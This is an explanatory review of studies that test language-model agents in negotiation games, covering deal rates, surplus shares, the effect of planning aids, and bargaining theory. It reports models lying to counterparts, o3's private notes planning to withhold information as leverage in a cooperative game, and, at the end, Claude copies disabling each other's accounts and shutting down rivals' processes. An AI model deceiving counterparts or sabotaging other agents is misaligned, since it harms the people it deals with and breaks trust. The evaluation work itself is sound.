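In Site Purchase, the buyer wants complete freedom over how to use the site, and the seller will sell only if the site's current use continues. Their price limits overlap, but no price can settle the conflict over use. An agent that looks only at price would wrongly identify a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA).

Zhu and colleagues used this case to decide which models to study further. They began with 326 models available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many companies, and 232 of them responded reliably. Each of those 232 played Site Purchase six times against a copy of itself. Of these, 149 models ended all six runs without a deal, and the other 83, or 36 percent, made a false agreement at least once. Zhu and colleagues report that models that fail this test often keep haggling over price, or obscure the conflict in ways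 that would not pass legal review.

Six runs are too few to show that a model reliably refuses impossible deals. A model that made a false agreement 10 percent of the time would still have a 53 percent chance of passing (0.9⁶). The rule also counts talks that ran out of rounds, so a pair could pass without recognising that no deal was possible.

A model may also face a mild opponent when it negotiates with its own copy. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both in PieArena's final group, but in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues they sold to o3 at a loss more often than any other seller.

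The 149 remaining models then played SnyderMed six times, again against their own copies. To stay in, a model had to reach a deal every time, with matching terms, no broken rules and a gain over both BATNAs. Only 20 did. Far more models failed this test than the first, which suggests that reliably completing a good deal with several issues was harder than refusing an impossible one. After removing models that were slow, unstable or nearly identical to others, and adding newly released ones, Zhu and colleagues ended up with 13 models.

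This selection makes the later results look better than they would for a typical model, because most models that signed bad deals or missed good ones had already been excluded. Every later case has a ZOPA, so the rest of the study cannot detect any tendency to make false agreements that the first test missed.

### Job offers

The main comparison with people uses SnyderMed. The human results come from students who played the same case as the models, unlike the figures that Jiang and Akçakır took from past studies. The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874 of the maximum joint surplus.

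Each of the 13 models then played against a copy of itself 20 times. GPT-5 averaged 0.960 of the maximum, Gemini 3 Pro 0.953 and Grok-4 0.943, all significantly higher than the students. Six models did significantly worse than the students, ranging from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.822 down to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.754. The other four did not differ significantly from the students.

These averages cover completed deals only. GPT-5 reached a deal in 19 of its 20 episodes, and its average falls to 0.912 if the impasse counts as zero. Gemini 3 Pro reached a deal in every episode, so its average stays at 0.953 and it moves into first place. Across all 13 models, 240 of 260 episodes (92 percent) ended in a deal. A model with that deal rate would have less than a two-thirds chance of completing six deals in a row, so achieving the perfect record required by the earlier test depended partly on luck.

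A score such as 0.754 is also hard to interpret without the payoffs. In the earlier example of a candidate and a recruiter, splitting both issues achieves 0.71 of the maximum joint surplus if both BATNAs are 0, but only 0.33 if both are 40. The students' score is a good benchmark for SnyderMed but not for other cases.

### Private notes on the other side's priorities

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models would find better trades if they kept track of what the other side wanted. Before each message, the model updated a private summary of the offers so far and the other side's apparent limits and priorities. It had to mark each priority as either stated by the other side or guessed. A second prompt then told the model to plan its next message and look for terms that mattered little to itself and a lot to the other side.

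With both aids, six models created significantly more joint surplus per deal, and no model remained significantly below the students. Most of the already strong models gained little. In a separate comparison of 12 models, three improved significantly with the summary alone, and six did with the summary and the plan together. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the plan's explicit advice to trade across issues.

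The aids improved results per deal, but some models reached fewer deals with them. The next table covers the six models that improved significantly. "Overall" counts an impasse as zero.

| Model | Deals in 20 episodes, without and with aids | Joint surplus per deal | Overall joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 18 → 18 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.84 |
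| ERNIE-4.5 | 16 → 16 | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Grok-3 | 19 → 15 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

Three of the six created more value overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse because it lost eight deals, too many to explain by chance. Across all 13 models, the aids raised the average per deal from 0.86 to 0.92, but the overall average barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78. Some deals may have been lost because matching terms were not submitted, which would be a problem with paperwork more than with bargaining.

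### When different models meet

Zhu and colleagues used Hire Talent, IP License and Service Quote for the games between different models. Every model played all the others in both roles, and each side opened half the episodes, for a total of 144 episodes per model in each case.

They then estimated every model's bargaining skill from its share of the surplus, using this formula for the expected share of the first side:

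share = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ₁ − θ₂ + γx + φ.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills, and φ is the advantage of the first side's role in that case. The value of x is 1 if the first side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, so γ measures the effect of speaking first. Without the planning aids, γ was −0.109, which means that between equally skilled models in balanced roles, the one that spoke first got about 47 percent. The role mattered more. In Service Quote, φ was 0.47, enough to give one side 62 percent.

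GPT-5 had the highest skill across the three cases, but the ranking varied by case. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in Hire Talent and eleventh of 13 in Service Quote. It also did significantly worse than the students at creating joint surplus in SnyderMed, the other job case. An agent can be good at getting a large share of a deal's value and still fail to find some of the available value when it bargains with a copy of itself.

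Deal rates across the three cases ranged from 78.9 percent for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5 percent for Grok-4.1-Fast. Models rarely accepted deals worth less than their own BATNA. Nine of the 13 met or exceeded it in more than 99 percent of their deals, and the lowest rate was 95 percent. Separating the cases with several issues from the price case reveals a pattern in the failures. The last column shows how often the model correctly calculated what the final deal was worth to it.

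| Model | Deal rate, several issues | Respected own BATNA, several issues | Respected own BATNA, price only | Calculated the deal's value correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 95.5% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Grok-3 | 92.7% | 97.0% | 100% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.6% | 96.1% | 100% | 12.0% |
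| ERNIE-4.5 | 79.9% | 93.0% | 99.1% | 44.8% |

Poor arithmetic is at least as plausible an explanation for these models' bad deals as the bias towards closing that Zhu and colleagues suggest. The four models that most often accepted less than their BATNA were also the four worst at calculating a deal's value, and they almost never made this mistake when price was the only term. A bias towards closing should have led to bad deals there too. However, GPT-4.1 nearly always got the exact value wrong but still respected its BATNA in 96.8 percent of deals, so a rough estimate was usually enough.

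The planning aids made this worse for GPT-4.1. It respected its BATNA less often in the cases with several issues, at a rate of 89.6 percent, and its average share of the surplus fell from 46 to 41 percent. The same aids had raised the joint surplus when it negotiated with a copy of itself, so aids that help two agents find a trade do not necessarily protect one of them from a bad deal with someone else.

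Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often made the final form invalid by adding explanations to it. In the cases with several issues, Opus submitted a valid form only 55.4 percent of the time. Its deal rate was still 94.1 percent because the scoring program could repair the forms. A stricter program would have recorded many of those deals as impasses.

### Lies and reputation

GPT-5 counted the lies in every transcript, with access to both sides' briefs. A lie could be an invented fact (such as a boss's refusal to approve an offer), a false statement about a private limit or BATNA, or a false claim about the rules. Bad arithmetic and vague statements such as "the budget is tight" did not count.

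Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Grok-4 about 11. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro lied more often in the price case than in the other cases. Zhu and colleagues think this is because negotiators arguing over price rely on claims about costs, urgency or rival offers, which the other side can't check.

Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. In 3,270 deals over several issues that left both sides better off than their BATNAs, an agent that told one more lie per message than its counterpart got 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus. That is a very large difference in lying, and for a more typical difference of one standard deviation, the increase was 1.86 points. The analysis adjusts for which models were playing but cannot show that the lies caused the increase, because agents that bargain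 harder may both lie more and get more of the surplus.

GPT-5.2 also rated each negotiator for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, to estimate how attractive it would be as a repeat business partner. Negotiators with better ratings tended to get a smaller share, by 1.77 percentage points for a typical difference in ratings. If that trade-off holds in practice, an agent that wins more in one deal could find it harder to get the next one, but PieArena can't test this because it has no repeat business.

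GPT-5.2 had the best reputation of the 13 models (0.644 out of 1) despite being among the most frequent liars. The reputation judge saw the conversation but not the briefs, so it could not recognise a lie about a private limit. The rating therefore measures how trustworthy an agent appears to someone without access to the briefs, as a business partner often would be.

The judges are also imperfect. Two people scored 96 transcripts, and their lie counts had a correlation of only 0.64. Among the model judges, GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.755 with the two people's average, compared with only 0.247 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.213 for DeepSeek-V3, so another judge could have produced quite different lie rates. In a test with eight models as judges, GPT judges counted about six more lies per 100 messages for GPT models than the other judges did, and rated those models' reputations 0.013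 higher. The reputation difference is larger than GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.637. Removing ratings by judges from the same family moved no model more than two places, so the broad order is more reliable than the choice of first place.

### Students against GPT-5

In Main Street, students sold a property to GPT-5, and the price divided a fixed surplus of $200,000. The main analysis covers 68 completed deals, half of them with the planning aids. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus, or about $120,600. It did significantly better than the students both with and without the aids, and the aids made no significant difference.

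The students were always the sellers, so this result can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of being the buyer. Such an advantage could be large, since in Service Quote, another price case, the estimated effect of the role alone was about as large as GPT-5's lead over the students.

Hire Talent avoids this problem because students played the recruiter in half of the 40 deals analysed and the candidate in the other half. GPT-5 had the planning aids throughout. Students got 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 got 46.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students' true average could plausibly be between 44.5 and 62.9 percent, so the experiment rules out a very large advantage for either side but does not show that they were equal.

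The agents outperformed the students in the price case but not in Hire Talent, so a short LessWrong post, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, goes too far in claiming that they "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation". Some of the participants were also not MBA students. In the 68 price deals, 28 students reported being on an MBA programme, 24 were on other business programmes, 9 studied something else and 7 did not say.

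The students all came from one institution, had taken a semester of negotiation training, and received coaching on multi-issue negotiations just before the exercise. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators, but their own result may not extend to people without training or to experts in a particular market.

Completing a deal also entered the students in a lottery for $200, which gave them a reason to agree that was not in their briefs. They reached a deal in 82 of 89 valid sessions in Main Street and 51 of 55 in Hire Talent. Zhu and colleagues drew the sessions for their main comparisons only from those that ended in a deal. An agent that pushed so hard that some students walked away would look no worse in those comparisons, even though both sides would have lost the surplus.

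### The Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December that Yale researchers had compared five leading models in simulated bargaining, but it did not name the models or the paper. The study is almost certainly the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, which matches it in size and number of models and has four Yale researchers among its five authors. Bergemann and colleagues published it in April 2026, so the December report does not add a test of newer models.

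The winner was o3, which got the largest share of the surplus in both roles. The table covers feasible episodes, and an impasse counts as zero in the overall shares.

| Model | Buyer's share per deal | Buyer's overall share | Seller's share per deal | Seller's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
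| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller to a high opening price followed by large concessions. On average, it opened at 3.04 times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of its remaining surplus in each round, more than any other seller. As a buyer, it had conceded the least.

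A seller with a limit of $100 that followed o3's average opening price and concessions would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 43 percent per round as a seller, so with the same limit and an opening price of $210, it would ask for $163 and then $136. After two large concessions, the first seller would still be asking for $5 more than the second. Its generosity would also be easy to overestimate, because most of what it gave up was a price that few buyers could have paid.

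o3 lost few deals by following this pattern. As a seller, it reached agreement in 95.6 percent of feasible episodes, compared with 91.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded more slowly. Bergemann and colleagues compare o3's approach to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. Starting high and coming down could reveal how hard each buyer would resist. o3 took 88.4 percent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7 percent against a copy of itself. But the experiment did not vary opening prices independently of the model, so it can't show that another model would do as well by copying o3's opening.

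Bergemann and colleagues also divided the episodes into five groups by the buyer's limit. As a buyer, o3 kept between 44 and 50 percent of the surplus in every group. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, kept only 17 percent when its limit was lowest and 30 percent when it was highest. Its deal rate rose from a low of 80 percent in the second group to 90 percent in the top group. A higher limit usually meant a wider ZOPA, so a poor strategy could more easily end in a deal. A test with only expensive items would have made Gemini 2.5 Flash look considerably more competent.

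## When a deal is evidence of cooperation

The choice of items, like other parts of a test's design, can make a weak buyer look competent. The experiments differ in what agents get without a deal, whom they bargain with and what counts as success. The newest experiment, in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), varied how much each agent knew about the other's values.

| Experiment | Form of the BATNA | Counterpart | Infeasible episodes | What counts as success |
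|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Akçakır | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not defined |
| Huang and Hadfi | None in the brief, limits assumed for scoring | GPT-4 with another personality | No | A deal within 20 rounds |
| Noh and Chang | Zero | GPT-4 Turbo with another personality | No | A deal, and money earned |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | A store's price, or 500 points | Other entrants' agents | No | Value claimed and created, impression, speed |
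| *LLM Rationalis?* | A price limit, with leverage described in words | A copy | No | Sale price |
| Ali | A fallback payoff | Copies | No | A plan that helps all three groups |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | A minimum score | Mostly copies, some greedy or hostile | No | Five of six minimums met, including two vetoes |
| *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* | A minimum score | Copies, one of them an adversary | No | Four of five votes |
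| Lee | A minimum score | Another small model | Yes | A valid deal or a declared impasse |
| Bergemann and colleagues | A price limit, zero without a deal | A copy or another model | Yes, a third | Surplus, with no loss-making deals |
| Zhang and colleagues | A price limit, zero without a deal | A program | Yes, a third | Surplus, and leaving when no deal is possible |
| Zhu and colleagues | A payoff if talks fail | Copies, other models, students | In one screening case | Surplus |
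| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Zero | A copy or another model | No | Surplus, before and after the cost of delay |
| Erdogan and colleagues, price game | Zero | A copy or another model | No | A deal that splits the surplus evenly |

The case for using such games to measure cooperation rests on four premises: a stated BATNA makes it possible to check whether a deal benefits both sides; an impasse in a feasible episode shows that the agents failed to cooperate; infeasible episodes separate cooperation from mere agreeableness; and agents' behavior in role-play predicts their behavior in real use.

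### Checking that both sides gained

If the brief gives the BATNA as a number, it is easy to check whether a deal benefits both sides. This is harder when the brief gives no usable number, as with the strong seller in *LLM Rationalis?*, or when the deal's value depends on conflicting forecasts, as in PieArena's licensing case.

Mutual benefit is also a low bar. In their price game, Erdogan and colleagues score each deal by

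W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's limit, c is the seller's limit and p is the price. This is the product in Nash's rule, rescaled so that an even split scores 1. A price at either limit scores 0, and so does an impasse. With limits of €2,100 and €1,700 for the espresso machine, a sale at €1,900 scores 1 and a sale at €2,090 scores about 0.1, although both are valid agreements.

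Agents can reach more deals while dividing the surplus less evenly. With six messages to bargain in, two copies of Grok 4.7 reached a deal in 80 percent of episodes when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and in every episode when they knew both limits. But the average score per deal fell from 0.89 to 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 that a 95–5 split scores. The agent that made the first offer took most of the surplus. Grok sellers who knew both limits got 98.7 percent on average when they made the first offer and 17.4 percent when they responded to one.

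When agents trade several goods, a deal can benefit both sides and still waste much of the available surplus. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents who each held a stock of two goods and preferred the good that the other agent had more of. Each agent knew how much it valued each good. In some conditions it also knew which good the other agent preferred, or exactly how much the other agent valued each good.

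A deal rate counts all deals equally, even when they produce different total gains. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents who knew only their own values swapped one unit of each good and got half of the maximum total gain. When they knew each other's preferred good, they swapped two units of each and got all of it. When they knew the exact values, one agent gave one unit for two, which was better for that agent but reduced the total to three-quarters of the maximum.

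That market isn't typical of Sonnet 5, which on average did better with exact values (85.6 percent of the maximum) than with preferences alone (72.1 percent). The pattern fits GPT-6 Sol better, whose average fell from 97.7 percent with preferences alone to 90.8 percent with exact values. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol also made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered both the other side's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such counteroffers, they rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and the first lost 22.5.

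Comparing the deal with each agent's BATNA would not reveal this loss if the first agent still did better than its BATNA. A scorer has to compare the deal with the best one available to detect it.

### When helping is free

An impasse in a feasible episode always wastes surplus, but it may happen because the agents were unwilling to compromise or because they were bad at negotiating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated these explanations in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a game in which no agent had to give anything up.

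Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at first. A public directory listed who held each piece. An agent could request any piece, and the holder could send it for free and keep a copy. Whoever completed a task got the revenue, but the researchers told every agent to cooperate to maximise the group's total revenue.

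A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting tasks immediately. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If a model still does badly when a program makes all the requests, the problem is in how it shares information, whereas doing badly when a program answers all its requests means the problem is in how it asks for information or submits tasks.

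| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The last two columns show that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had different problems, though both would otherwise look like poor cooperators. Gemini shared well when other agents' requests reached it, but had trouble asking and submitting. o3 asked and submitted almost perfectly once it no longer had to decide whether to share.

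The researchers also read the private reasoning that agents wrote before acting. In 39.3 percent of o3's notes, they found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. A $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task paid, nearly tripled o3's output to about half of the optimum.

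The evidence about o3-mini is weaker. When nothing was automated, it answered about 95 percent of requests truthfully, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of withholding information. Its output fell by two-thirds when a program made the requests, although this should have made the work easier. The automated requests therefore seem to have changed how o3-mini behaved, so its low score in that condition can't cleanly measure its normal willingness to share. With only eight models, all since superseded, the study also can't establish that ability and cooperation are unrelated in general.

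The result for o3 matters because the same model closed 98 percent of feasible deals as a buyer in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues. Each of those deals earned it money, while sharing information in the costless game earned it nothing. Two entirely selfish agents can reach a deal that benefits both, so a high rate of valid agreements shows that agents can find and accept mutual gains, but it doesn't show that either cares what the other gets.

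Agents that are willing to cooperate can also fail. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents had no competing interests, so reluctance to help each other probably doesn't explain the errors.

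### Why rational bargainers miss good deals

Some impasses are neither unwillingness nor incompetence. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to them. Their values come independently from ranges that overlap, so neither can be sure that a deal is possible. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

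- The two sides trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's, given what it knows.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Both sides gain from misrepresenting their values. Suppose the item is worth 80 to the buyer and 50 to the seller. One way to remove the incentive to lie is to charge the buyer 50, the seller's value, and pay the seller 80, the buyer's value. Neither side can then improve its price by exaggerating, because that price depends only on what the other side reports. But an outsider has to supply the missing 30. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure avoids the need for outside money without losing some trades that would benefit both sides.

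The theorem covers free conversation as well as formal bids, so it applies to agents that chat for ten rounds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys trading rules from floor trading to AI agents and concludes that impossibility results have held through each change in technology, although where their cost falls has changed.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade.

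Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This game has many equilibria. In the linear one, each side's price rises in a straight line with its value:

- buyer's offer = 2v/3 + 1/12
- seller's asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4

To see where the buyer's formula comes from, consider a buyer who raises an offer B slightly. The buyer wins a few more trades, each worth v − B, with sellers who were asking just over B. But the buyer also pays half of the increase on every trade that would have happened anyway. Sellers' asking prices start at 1/4 and are evenly distributed, so the number of those trades is proportional to B − 1/4. The gain and the cost balance when

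v − B = (B − 1/4)/2,

which gives B = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning gives the seller's formula.

The two sides trade if 2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4. They therefore miss every deal with a joint surplus below a quarter of the full range. On a scale from 0 to 100, a buyer with a value of 70 offers 55 and a seller with a value of 50 asks for 58.33, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 20. If the buyer's value is 80 instead, the buyer offers 61.67 and they trade at 60.

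The chance that v exceeds c is 1/2, and the chance that v exceeds c by at least 1/4 is ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32. So only 9/16 of the feasible trades happen, about 56 percent. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 27/32 of the total expected surplus, about 84 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy can do better on average with these values.

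Simpler procedures can do worse. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, describe one in which the seller names a price and the buyer can only accept or refuse. With the same uniform values, a seller who values the item at c does best by asking for (1 + c)/2. Half of the feasible trades then happen, and they produce three-quarters of the possible surplus.

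Durvasula and Roughgarden mainly study a harder problem, where one side's information affects what the item is worth to the other. The seller of a used car may know about a fault, for example, so a buyer has reason to wonder why the price is low. This suspicion hinders trade, as do each side's attempts to get a better price. They find broad conditions under which the two sides still get at least a constant fraction of the possible gains. Most role-play briefs remove this problem by fixing what the item is worth to each side. If a designer gave the seller a secret about the item's quality, more impasses would be rational.

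These calculations make a very high deal rate harder to interpret. The models that Bergemann and colleagues tested closed 93.9 percent of feasible deals even though their limits were private. Their limits came from different ranges, so 56 percent is not the right benchmark, but rational bargainers who knew those ranges would still have to miss some feasible deals. The models may have conceded or revealed more than their own interests justified. In a person, that could be cooperativeness or naivety, and we can't tell which from the deal rate.

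A scorer can learn more from the size of the missed deals. Rational caution mostly makes agents miss deals with a small surplus, so it is a weak explanation for missing a large one. Whether caution justifies a missed deal also depends on the rules of the game. GPT-4o-mini left a negotiation with the program built by Zhang and colleagues after one counteroffer, when the ZOPA was 20.7 wide on a scale of about 100. That would be too narrow for a trade in the sealed-offer game. But GPT-4o-mini could have stayed for several more rounds without penalty, so the theory of the sealed-offer game does not justify its exit.

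### When private information is no excuse

Private information makes an impasse unavoidable only under some conditions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a supplier and a retailer bargain over an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop. Only the retailer knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40.

When demand has a standard deviation of 10, the best contract creates a surplus of about 2,160 if demand is high and about 960 if it is low. The supplier doesn't know whether demand is high or low, but it knows that a profitable contract exists in both cases. Because of this certainty, the game doesn't meet the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

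In the study's benchmark equilibrium, the two sides always agree within two rounds. If the retailer opens, they agree immediately. If the supplier opens, it proposes a contract that a high-demand retailer accepts. A low-demand retailer instead makes a counteroffer in the second round, which the supplier accepts. Private information therefore delays agreement by at most one round.

The 1.1 percent of negotiations that ended without a deal were therefore avoidable failures. The models' slower pace is harder to judge. The strongest models averaged 3.25 rounds and the weakest 2.75, but the strongest captured more of the surplus before any deduction for delay. A designer who treated slow agreement as reluctance to cooperate would wrongly rank the strongest models below the weakest. The deduction depends on discount rates that the researchers wrote into the prompts.

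Erdogan and colleagues tested the effect of private information more directly by changing what the agents knew while keeping the models and payoffs fixed. In the price game with four messages, two copies of GPT-5.1 agreed 70 percent of the time when they knew that a profitable price existed but not what it was, and 93.3 percent of the time when they knew both limits. Missing information could therefore explain most of the original impasses, but not the 6.7 percent of negotiations that still failed when the agents knew both limits.

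But more information can also lead to worse results. In another game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. A program ranked the buyers' offers from highest to lowest and the sellers' prices from lowest to highest, and paired them in that order. A pair traded if the offer was at least as high as the seller's price. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains when agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost, but 64.1 percent when they knew all the exact values. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent.

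The program still matched buyers and sellers who could have gained from trading, but the sellers asked for more and the buyers offered less. If a seller with a cost of 50 knows that the buyer would pay 80, it might ask for 75. The buyer also knows the seller's cost and might offer 55. Each side wants most of the 30 points, and neither can revise its price. These impasses come from conflicting demands, which a short conversation might have resolved.

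Agents can also make up for some missing information by talking. When the agents trading two goods had twelve messages instead of two, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points if each agent initially knew only its own values, and by 2.8 points if the agents knew everything from the start. A low message limit in a test can therefore make agents look uncooperative when they only lacked time to exchange facts.

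A mediator also worked, with close to optimal results when Erdogan and colleagues gave it the agents' exact values and told it to maximise the total gain, subject to both agents' acceptance. On the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better when they knew less about each other. Because the researchers supplied the true values, the mediator did not have to persuade the agents to reveal them honestly, which is the central difficulty in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

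### Refusing a bad deal

Infeasible episodes show which agents agree to deals too readily. More than a third of the models that Zhu and colleagues first screened did so in these episodes.

But an agent can pass without caring about the other side. Suppose the restaurant owner can get €2,300 from the auction house and the café owner can buy from the dealer for €2,100. At €2,200, both would lose by signing, so a selfish agent on either side would refuse. Infeasible episodes can therefore distinguish sound judgment from agreeableness, but not a cooperative agent from a selfish one that calculates well.

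A price of €2,350 would be more revealing. The restaurant owner would gain €50 and the café owner would lose €250. If a confused café owner offers that much, the restaurant owner can accept without breaching their own limit. A scorer would record a false agreement and attribute the mistake to the buyer, but would not record the seller's willingness to profit from it. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 was the buyer in nearly all such loss-making sales.

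o3 did not have the sellers' limits in its brief, so those sales are weak evidence that it would knowingly harm a counterpart. A designer could test this by showing one agent both limits in an infeasible episode and having the other agent offer a losing price. Erdogan and colleagues showed both limits to the agents in some conditions of their price game, but every pair of limits they used had a ZOPA.

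That choice also made some sensible behaviour look like failure. The agents were told that each limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, which implies that half of all pairs have no possible deal. A seller with a limit of 80 would expect only a one-in-four chance that the buyer could pay more, so without further information it would have good reason to doubt that a deal was possible. But the scoring would count any impasse as a missed opportunity, which would favour an agent that assumed without good reason that a deal existed.

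Feasible episodes can still show that a model is too agreeable if the program records every attempt to accept a loss-making offer. In the same price game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such an offer in 8.9 percent of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's limit, 5.6 percent when it knew that a profitable price existed, and none when it knew both limits. The prompt always included the model's own limit, so it had enough information to reject these offers in all three conditions.

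Tests of frontier models also need many infeasible episodes, because false agreements have become rare. Zhang and colleagues saw one in 7,800. If an agent makes none in 200 episodes, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent. That rate is small for comparing models, but it might matter to a company whose agents negotiate thousands of contracts.

### From a written brief to a real person

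In a role-play, the agent gets a brief describing what its side wants. Real users may never have put a number on their preferences and may leave out things that matter to them. Anthropic has run two markets in which Claude agents traded on behalf of its employees.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to trade, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. These interviews gave the agents something close to a role brief. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack channels, and participants later met to exchange the goods. Erdogan and colleagues report that about 70 people took part in December 2025, and that their agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

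The agents in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had less information. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated on a trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with their agent's.

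Agents and the people they represented agreed on which of two books was better for 61 percent of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50 percent. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about those people.

In an invented example, two agents consider swapping the books they hold, and each thinks its person would prefer the other agent's book. If each has a 61 percent chance of being right, and the chances are independent, both people gain only 37 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.61). A scorer that used only the agents' beliefs would count every such swap as a valid agreement. The 37 percent figure is only illustrative, because agents would probably be right more often when one book was an obvious match.

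The BATNA was also unusually poor, because people had brought books they no longer wanted. Almost any readable book might be better than keeping the old one, so a high deal rate would have been weak evidence of good matches.

A BATNA role-play therefore tests only how well an agent bargains once it knows what its side wants. Project Swap suggests that agents can do this well and still disappoint their users because they don't know enough about them. A poor result is more informative than a good one. If an agent accepts a deal worse than the BATNA written in its prompt, there is little reason to expect it to protect one it has to work out itself.

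Anthropic also repeated each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, so the large effects of prompts in some role-plays may not carry over to real markets. But the comparison depends on how different the models and the instructions were. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the levels of patience announced in the prompts explained far more of how the surplus was split than the models' ability did. The split also varied by developer. When models played against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

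Real agents may also be able to change each other's alternatives, which a typical role-play fixes in the brief. Anthropic put three copies of a Claude model to work on the same computer program and told each to rewrite it in a different language without mentioning the other copies. This resembled an infeasible episode because the agents could not all succeed, but here they could interfere with each other's work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes.

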